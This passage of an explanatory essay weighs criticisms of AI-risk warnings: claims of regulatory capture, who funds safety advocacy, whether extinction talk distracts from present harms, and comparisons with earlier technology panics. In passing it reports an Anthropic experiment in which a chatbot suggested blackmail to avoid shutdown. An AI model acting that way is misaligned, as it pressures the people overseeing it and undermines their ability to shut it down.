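One alternative is to measure what models can do. In November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed drawbacks, including that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn skills such as writing code. Such a limit would have a clear advantage for competition, because a start-up far behind the leaders would never reach it.

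### What regulators have done to the companies that warn

If Anthropic has been trying to capture the US government, it has had little success so far. On June 12, 2026, three days after the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department used export controls to force it to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, even though the president's executive order on AI disclaims any licensing requirement.

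The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, then subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in October. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

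The warnings also haven't won the companies much political support in Washington. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that AI leaders are becoming "a monumental political liability". On September 29 the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, but VandeHei and Allen found that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

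None of this disproves the charge, since a plan can fail and Stigler's theory is about who ends up shaping the rules. Anthropic might also have expected a friendlier government. But the June withdrawal suggests another motive for the leaked bill. Officials had just taken away the company's best products at short notice, and the draft would require them to show an imminent risk of mass harm before doing so again. In his November essay, Amodei also asks for a well-defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Protecting itself from a hostile government is self-interested, but it is a different aim from shutting out start-ups.

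### How to tell capture from sincere support

A company that sincerely fears AI and a company that wants a monopoly will often ask for similar laws. Even a rule that covers small firms is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because a sincere safety advocate would also want to regulate a small developer that could build something dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and modify. A company's position on provisions where safety and profit conflict is better evidence of its motives.

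American clean air rules in the late 1970s had a provision of this kind, which required new coal power stations to install equipment to remove sulphur even if they burned low-sulphur coal. This made cleaner coal from the western states less attractive and protected mines in the east. The requirement made sense as a way to sell dirty coal but not as a way to clean the air. The equivalent in AI would be a rule that burdens Anthropic's competitors without making anybody safer, such as a costly licence for small models with no dangerous abilities. The leaked bill's wide definition of a frontier developer could come close to this, depending on what the bill would require of smaller firms.

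A company's private lobbying is also evidence of its motives. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In Anthropic's case, the leaked draft would let the government block a model only when mass harm was imminent. In November, after the backlash, Amodei publicly supported blocking any model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", a much broader power. If the revised bill includes that power, it will be hard to describe as an attempt to keep regulators away, but if it keeps the old limits, Hashim's suspicion will look better founded. Anthropic's position on the FRONTIER Act, or on another bill it did not write, would also be informative.

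A company can show that it means what it says by following a proposed rule before the law requires it. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators, and Stanton reports that it delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It also waits 14 days after training each model before using it for research on improving future models. That wait is a real restriction, but it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for everyone. He would say that a company that waits three months alone falls behind less careful rivals. That is a fair reason for wanting a law, although it is also convenient for Anthropic.

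Stigler judged regulation by looking at who gained from it. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, so researchers could start to judge it the same way by checking whether fewer new companies are training large models, whether firms are holding their revenue just under $500 million, and whether start-ups outside the law are paying to comply with it anyway. A fall in the number of new companies would not be enough to show that the law was responsible, because training a frontier model costs far more than the paperwork.

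## The view that safety advocates make their living from fear

Authors, charity staff, campaigners and researchers on grants have no AI model to sell and no competitors to shut out. Critics say they still profit from fear, because donors pay them to work on a danger and would stop if the danger went away. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 David Sacks called them the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and blamed their "propaganda money" for Americans' distrust of AI.

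### How fear can reward the people who spread it

Andrew Ng described the incentives to warn about AI doom in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his newsletter, The Batch, at Halloween 2024. Some apply mainly to companies, but others apply much more widely. Warnings draw attention to whoever issues them. They let a politician pose as a saviour by promising laws against an extinction that other politicians ignore. They can also create customers for a firm that helps AI developers comply with new rules.

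As an example of the last incentive, Ng mentioned a prominent backer of SB 1047, the California safety bill that Newsom vetoed. The description fits Dan Hendrycks. He runs the Center for AI Safety, which sponsored the bill, and he co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. Hendrycks gave up his Gray Swan shares in July 2024 after critics pointed out the conflict of interest. The complaint was fair, but few safety advocates own a business like that.

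Ng is more convincing on how people's views harden. He has seen people begin with mild statements about AI, receive attention or praise for them, and become more alarmist over time. After that they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said, and none of this requires them to lie.

The YouTuber Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the same research paper. It then reached 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Results like this can give creators a strong incentive to look for the most frightening detail, whatever they believe about AI.

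Ng admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he would rather argue about policies. The incentives he describes could lead an advocate to drift towards alarm, but they do not show which advocates have done so. Optimists face similar pressures. Ng himself runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups, and his audience is largely people who want to build AI.

### Who pays for the work

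Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, has done the most to trace the funding of AI safety advocacy. She wrote in Techdirt in 2023 that organisations linked to effective altruism had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and some of its members prioritise preventing human extinction. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Weiss-Blatt reported that it provided over 90% of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement on extinction.

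Weiss-Blatt later raised her total, explaining in a post on X that her two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it brought them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The $665 million was a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, so one donation makes up roughly half of her total. The institute is spending it over many years. The gift also means her earlier claim that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of the institute's funds can't be true of the institute's whole history.

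These sums are large for a small field, but they include technical research on how to control AI systems, some of it at OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are not a publicity budget. Even $1.5 billion over a decade is a twentieth of what Anthropic raised in one funding round in February 2026.

Weiss-Blatt's better argument is that much of the money comes from a handful of donors. She mapped hundreds of organisations and concluded on this basis that they are "not a grassroots movement" but a top-down one. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network is "more fragmented and less sinister" than that, since groups that share similar language don't necessarily coordinate. Both can be right, because charities that have no contact with each other may still avoid offending the same donor.

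### Fellows in Congress

Money can also buy political influence. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some were already involved in negotiations over AI legislation. Critics feared that the fellows' network would focus Congress on long-term risks and steer it away from rules that would restrict AI companies sooner.

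Many fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical expertise and helps place them in government for a year or two. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that Open Philanthropy, Horizon's initial funder, was also an early backer of OpenAI. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy disclosed in the grant announcement that its head shared a house with Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic with Dario.

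Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest because the fellows could help write laws that matter to their funder. Horizon replied that the programme has no policy agenda of its own and doesn't select applicants by ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That answers only part of the objection. People who apply for a fellowship in AI policy probably already think AI policy is important, so a programme can end up with like-minded fellows without selecting for ideology.

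*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro 2023), *Fortune*'s account of the story, describes the influence as covert. That goes too far, at least for the first class of fellows, because Open Philanthropy had announced that it was supporting 15 people and published their names. Some of them worked on biosecurity rather than AI. But a voter who called a senator's office about AI would not have known that a private donor was paying the adviser they spoke to.

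### What individual advocates gain

Salaries are the most common benefit. American charities have to report the pay of their directors and best-paid staff in public tax filings, so anyone can check whether the head of a particular charity is getting rich. The size of a grant to an organisation is a poor guide to what its head earns, because the grant also pays for computing, rent and other people's wages.

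Online creators are a new group of paid advocates. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects by April 2026, and its programme's application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. A separate eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's impact on society, including workplace automation as well as catastrophe. ControlAI, a British campaign group, found that paying established creators worked far better than making its own videos. The videos on its YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

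Creators don't always agree with the groups that sponsor them. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode that ControlAI sponsored, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Groups on the other side also pay creators. According to PulseAugur's *Billionaires fund influencers to frame China's AI as a US threat*, *Wired* reported that Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to a super PAC that wants light regulation, was paying influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat.

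Books are an obvious way to profit from fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they say on the book's website that they spent the whole advance on publicity and that the royalties go to the institute to repay it for staff time. If so, they are not getting rich from sales, though the institute also pays their salaries and a bestseller may attract donations to it. Speaking fees are harder to assess because neither speakers nor the companies that hire them usually publish them.

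Status may matter more than income to people who could earn good money elsewhere. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control, has appeared in a viral video with Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary that also features Yudkowsky. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) complains that the film puts Yudkowsky, whom she describes as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction, next to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He did write some, but he has also written about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, which better explains why the film-makers wanted him. Still, a person whom senators and film-makers seek out because of a prediction would lose a lot of status by abandoning it.

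### Whether they could earn more elsewhere

Many safety advocates could make much more money at the companies they criticise. Ladish was a security engineer at Anthropic and left in 2022, when the company was a year old and its shares were worth a tiny fraction of what they are now. Campaign finance records give a sense of how wealthy those who stayed have become. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in a tracker of federal filings, lists gifts that Anthropic's technical staff made to a pro-regulation political network in June 2026. One employee gave $999,900 and another $500,000. Jan Leike, who moved to Anthropic after resigning from OpenAI, gave $400,000. People who can give away that much have made more money from AI than almost anyone can make by warning about it at a charity.

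This is a good reply about engineers but a weak one about everyone else. A campaign organiser, a policy fellow or a video maker usually couldn't get a job training models at Anthropic, so their pay should be compared with what they would earn at another charity or in another office. Working at a safety charity can also lead to a job at an AI company. Over the past decade, donors' grants created what *The Philadelphia Inquirer* calls a "pipeline of talent" into AI labs, universities and government.

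Defenders also point out that Yudkowsky co-founded his institute in 2000 and was writing about the dangers of AI long before Open Philanthropy first gave it a grant in 2016. Donors such as Moskovitz had already made their fortunes and did not need AI risk to earn a living. This history contradicts the idea that the founders invented the danger to attract grants, but it doesn't address the motives of people who joined later, when there were salaries, fellowships and a career path.

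It also does not deal with selection. *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, argues that a funder "never has to edit a sentence" because it can choose people who already agree with it. The newsletter's writer had applied for a grant as someone who sees AI as an industrial revolution, and expected a refusal. A refusal would prove little, since funders turn down many applicants for ordinary reasons, but the general argument is sound. Donors who think AI may kill everyone will mostly support people who take that seriously, so the number of worried researchers at these charities partly reflects the donors' opinions.

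The third common reply is that most causes have paid staff. Cancer charities pay people to warn about cancer, and people don't conclude from this that the danger is made up. The comparison is fair on salaries, but cancer charities can be caught exaggerating because hospitals and governments record cancer deaths. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way, so an advocate could overstate the risk for years without being caught.

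### Dependence on a few donors

Dependence on a few donors is a more serious problem than high pay. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes an AI and biosecurity researcher in Washington who thought policymakers were absorbing the idea of existential risk through repetition, often with little evidence. The researcher spoke anonymously "to avoid losing funding". This is one person's fear, and no funder is known to have punished anyone for such a remark, but self-censorship of this kind would be hard to detect. The political scientist Daniel Drezner writes that without other sources of money, scholars of existential risk will gravitate to rich donors and "resist speaking truth to money".

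This pressure may not always make the warnings louder. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer and another of the field's main donors, were early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told *The Philadelphia Inquirer* that safety advocates don't raise the alarm to help AI companies, but that many risk being "too cozy" with them. He worries that they hesitate to propose measures that would hurt the companies too much. A charity that relies on an investor in Anthropic has a reason to say AI is dangerous, but also a reason not to demand that Anthropic stop building it. This kind of interest is a weaker explanation for groups that call for a complete halt, such as Yudkowsky's.

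### Money for and against regulation in the 2026 midterms

Opponents of regulation also have donors. In the 2026 midterm elections, both sides spent heavily through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The network raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run an investment firm together, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million.

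The network had announced a larger sum. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Some of the difference may be pledges, or money for Build American AI, a group in the network that does not have to name its donors. The spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) says the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

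Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). By August Anthropic had given the nonprofit $40 million, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported, and Amodei had personally given $1 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the use of its gifts on elections. But a donation that pays for a group's other work lets the group spend more of its remaining funds on candidates.

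| Money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for work on existential risk from AI (Weiss-Blatt) | $1.1–1.5 billion | About a decade, including research and unspent gifts |
| Leading the Future (Citation Needed) | $80.8 million | Raised by its super PACs for the midterms |
| Public First Action (Axios) | Over $80 million | Raised by June 2026, not only for elections |
| AI super PACs on both sides (Stan) | $79 million | Spent on races for Congress |

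The two sides spent similar amounts on candidates. By late June, groups that favoured safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and groups that favoured innovation had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total for the whole campaign at $79 million, and Leading the Future reported spending $37.6 million in its filings. These figures don't support the view that poorly funded campaigners faced a rich industry. But much of the money for regulation came from Anthropic and its staff, who are part of that industry, rather than from the charities that Weiss-Blatt describes.

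The companies also spend money on federal lobbying. In 2024 Meta reported spending about $24 million, on many subjects besides AI, while OpenAI reported $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. OpenAI and Anthropic have both spent more since then. The three companies' lobbyists don't all want the same thing, so the sum of these figures is not a total for spending against regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. That isn't a total for spending against regulation either, because it includes money from both OpenAI's allies and Anthropic.

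Neither side gained much from its spending. The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York, where the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who helped write the state's AI safety law. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future then lost the general election race it spent the most on, a Senate race in South Carolina, where its candidate's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Altman, whose company's president was among the largest donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

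## The view that warnings distract from present harms

Many researchers who study the damage AI already does think that talk of extinction makes that damage harder to stop. Their claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms is called the distraction hypothesis. They fear that lawmakers will prepare for a rogue superintelligence while police keep arresting the wrong people because of faulty software. Unlike David Sacks, these researchers want stricter rules for AI companies.

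### The critics' case

Two of the best-known critics are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Both co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In March 2023, days after the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" of AI. The harms they listed were the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that describing AI as a powerful mind shifts the blame from the company that built it to the machine.

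This criticism was partly unfair, because the letter included questions about propaganda and lost jobs. Gebru and colleagues also agreed with its proposal for telling real media from synthetic. But the letter did not mention the people who filter disturbing AI output for low pay, or the artists whose work the companies had used without permission.

In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna, research director at Gebru's institute, accuse AI companies of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They say AI already causes harm, and cite wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages.

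Gebru repeated the charge on October 1, 2026. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) quotes her as saying that Musk, Altman and Amodei market their systems as superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation", to avoid liability under existing laws. The companies had signed their voluntary accord at the White House two days earlier, which gave her complaint some support. Amodei's proposal for binding legislation two months later fits it less well.

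The editors of *Nature* had taken the critics' side in June 2023, under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises their two main reasons. The first is that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other to build AI, which brings the companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, at the expense of everyone else with a stake in it.

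Jacob Coxon's resignation revived the argument. On September 14, 2026, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained that asking people to choose between apocalypse and redemption means asking them to ignore data centres and AI weapons. The same day, Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, blamed the press. He accepts that criminals could use AI to make biological weapons or attack a power grid, and that companies could use it to deny people health care. But he thinks the coverage hid the deadlier problem that American regulators no longer function. If he is right, more attention to present harms wouldn't reduce them much either, because no working regulator could act on it.

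Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, makes a moral objection that holds whether or not the warnings draw attention away from present harms. In an interview quoted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says AI already threatens low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people, among others. She argues that waiting for a danger that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that harm to the others doesn't matter until then. Her objection applies to people who call present harms trivial next to extinction, but not to those who work on both kinds of danger.

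### What "distraction" could mean

The hypothesis could mean that individuals worry less about present harms, that journalists and lawmakers spend less time on them, or that money and talented people go to other problems. One of these can happen without the others. For example, voters might be as worried as ever about biased software while a Senate committee spends its only AI hearing of the month on superintelligence.

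The critics describe two ways in which warnings could distract from present harms. The first is by making those harms seem small in comparison. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that misinformation and threats to privacy "look inconsequential when stacked up against human annihilation". The second is by taking up limited attention. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* points out that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from each other about what to attend to, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing. The first is mainly a theory about individuals, while the second applies more strongly to newspapers and legislatures, which have limited pages and days in session.

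### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

The best evidence on individuals comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three studies, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results afterwards.

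One group of participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be if they happened.

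The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who read them rated AI's capability of causing existential harm higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3. Study 3 also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the increase was 0.31 points, but this was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

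If the distraction hypothesis is right, the same headlines should lower people's ratings of present harms. The table gives the change in those ratings, with the corrected p-value in brackets. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
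|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability of causing them (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one is statistically significant. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

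The one decrease is what the contrast theory predicts. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would have less impact if they happened, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger Study 3 did not find this decrease, and its published p-value suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Still, the impact question is the weakest of the measures. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, which is strange if they took the question literally.

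The experiments also measured reactions immediately after people had read five headlines. Months of coverage could have a different effect, and so could a warning from someone like Coxon who has quit a job over the danger. The participants were an opt-in panel from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. They could also rate both kinds of danger highly without having to choose between them. A person who cares equally about extinction and biased software may still have time to write to Congress about only one of them.

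In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" come at the cost of concern about present ones. Later polls support this. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose between 2025 and 2026, as warnings of extinction also grew louder. The warnings probably don't make individuals worry less about present harms.

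But the critics were mostly complaining about institutions, and an experiment on newspaper readers can't show what editors would have printed, what a committee would have debated or what a foundation would have funded if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Lawmakers and the press

Lawmakers kept working on present harms after the warnings of spring 2023. Between June and November of that year, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on liability for AI content, privacy, workers' rights, elections and deepfakes. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, has warned that talk of existential harm diverts resources and legislators' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". In California, Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, the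 bill about catastrophic risks.

Counts of bills are a crude measure of attention, since most bills never become law. They also don't show how many more bills there would have been without the warnings. Some institutions clearly did give priority to existential risk. At the international AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to it, and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. That division of labour is sensible unless those bodies fail to do the work, in which case it distracts from present harms.

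A more recent case is Senator Bernie Sanders, who hosted a panel in 2026 on "The Existential Threat of AI". Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, called it the latest stop on his "descent into doomerism". The panel and his planned bill show that existential risk now takes up some of a prominent senator's time, but this is evidence of distraction only if he had been spending that time on present harms.

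News coverage seems to focus on present harms more than academic research does. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news articles with the papers behind the MIT Risk Repository, a database of AI risks. The news articles gave more weight to tangible effects on society, such as economic and environmental damage. Misinformation ranked only seventh among the types of risk in the academic papers but was more prominent in the news. The comparison was published a year before Coxon resigned, so it can't show whether Bode's complaint about the coverage that followed is justified.

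Google searches are a rough measure of public interest. After extinction reached the headlines in spring 2023, searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and copyright were all more common than in the preceding months. But interest in AI generally was also growing, so these searches might have grown even more without talk of extinction. In a statistical model that allows for this general interest, interest in existential risk had no clear effect on searches for ten of fourteen present-harm topics, organisations and advocates. It was associated with slightly fewer searches about AI ethics and copyright, but with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and for Bender. The model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely, so these small effects could easily be spurious.

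### Grants and careers

Grants to groups that work on present harms grew as the warnings spread. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave another $1.33 million over three years. In 2021 Ford also gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years, followed in August 2023 by $1.1 million over two years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without setting a deadline.

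This is still far less than the billion dollars or more that Weiss-Blatt counted for work on existential risk. But that money was not necessarily taken from AI ethics. Dustin Moskovitz and other donors in effective altruism might otherwise have paid for work on pandemics or malaria, and Ford's grants suggest that the usual funders of AI ethics did not shift their funding to existential risk. The figures cover only a few donors and stop in 2023, before the largest wave of warnings.

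There is less evidence on whether concern about existential risk draws talent away from work on present harms. Donors who worry about existential risk have paid for fellowships, including the congressional ones that *Politico* wrote about. A young researcher who takes one can't spend the same year auditing a welfare agency's software, but it is unclear whether they would have done so otherwise, since some would have gone to train models at Google. A study could help answer this by comparing the careers of similar graduates who narrowly won or missed a safety fellowship.

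### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues set out the critics' reasoning as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on AI that does not exist yet. The second is that these effects, if they exist, distract from present harms.

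The philosophers find little support for any of the four claims. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth and may also explain the rise in warnings. Executives dominate policy discussions, but they also dominated them in tobacco and energy, where they played risks down. The philosophers argue that companies still attend to present harms, citing Google's decision in 2024 to take an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. They cite Newsom and Biden as evidence that politicians do too.

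They also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention is not always zero-sum. A rule aimed at one kind of danger can also reduce the other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing systems can make other existential risks worse. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, by Brauner and Chan in *Time*, argues that dealing with present problems could help to prevent extinction. The disclosure that Gebru wants from AI companies would also help safety advocates. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there are some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean their training data, which might do nothing to stop a system from escaping control.

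One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter Gebru attacked. Their reasoning doesn't depend on his employer, but some of their evidence is out of date. Since they wrote, the heads of the frontier AI companies have steered public discussion towards future risks, in essays that newspapers around the world reported. A critic could also give up all four effects and keep *Noema*'s simpler argument that attention is finite. That argument needs only one further premise, that attention to existential risk displaces attention to present harms rather than to sport, celebrities or other news. Nobody has shown this, and the evidence from 2023 tends to count against it.

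### How likely a catastrophe must be to deserve attention

The philosopher Huw Price replied to *Nature*'s editors that even if warnings do take some attention from present harms, that would be a fault only if the warnings don't deserve it. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) states a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

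His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated that the actual risk was closer to 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. A 1 in 10 million chance that eight billion people will die amounts to 800 expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number killed). A 1% chance amounts to 80 million.

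Calling a warning "fearmongering" does not show that the risk is improbable enough to set aside. The word describes a speaker's aim or an audience's feelings, and a person can spread fear about a real danger. To justify setting the risk aside, *Nature*'s editors would have needed strong grounds for thinking that Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, and others who share his concern were almost certainly wrong. Price thinks they could not have had the expertise for that, and calls their dismissiveness "little short of reckless".

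An obvious objection is that this rule would let anyone demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. Price answers that people should listen to experts about which dangers are credible, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is persuasive, although those probabilities are personal judgements that change with the wording of a survey question. Bender and Hanna, who regard all-powerful machines as a fantasy, would not accept these estimates as evidence. But they would have to be extraordinarily confident to put the risk below 1 in 10 million.

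The rule shows that existential risk should be on a government's agenda, but not that it should come first or take up most of the time. Wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography are already happening, so they belong on the agenda without any argument about probability. Price wants governments to deal with both existential risk and present harms, and thinks that quarrelling over which is the real danger has itself been a distraction.

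## The view that the alarm repeats earlier technology panics

Under Huw Price's rule, governments should take an AI disaster seriously unless it is extremely improbable. A common reply is that similar warnings about earlier machines keep turning out wrong. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, calls such panics "unnecessary and overblown". He recalls that newspapers in the 1940s described the first electronic computers as a "controlled monster" that might soon take control. Smith (2026), in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, likens the alarm about AI to the fuss over the year 2000 computer bug, while Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, likens it to the response to Covid.

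Other critics compare alarm about AI with older predictions of disaster. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls a British prime minister's prediction after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. People expected chemical weapons to do this, but armies hardly used them in the Second World War. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war.

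Unlike the charge of profit, this view allows everyone involved to be sincere. People in a panic believe what they are saying.

### Moral panics and the people who start them

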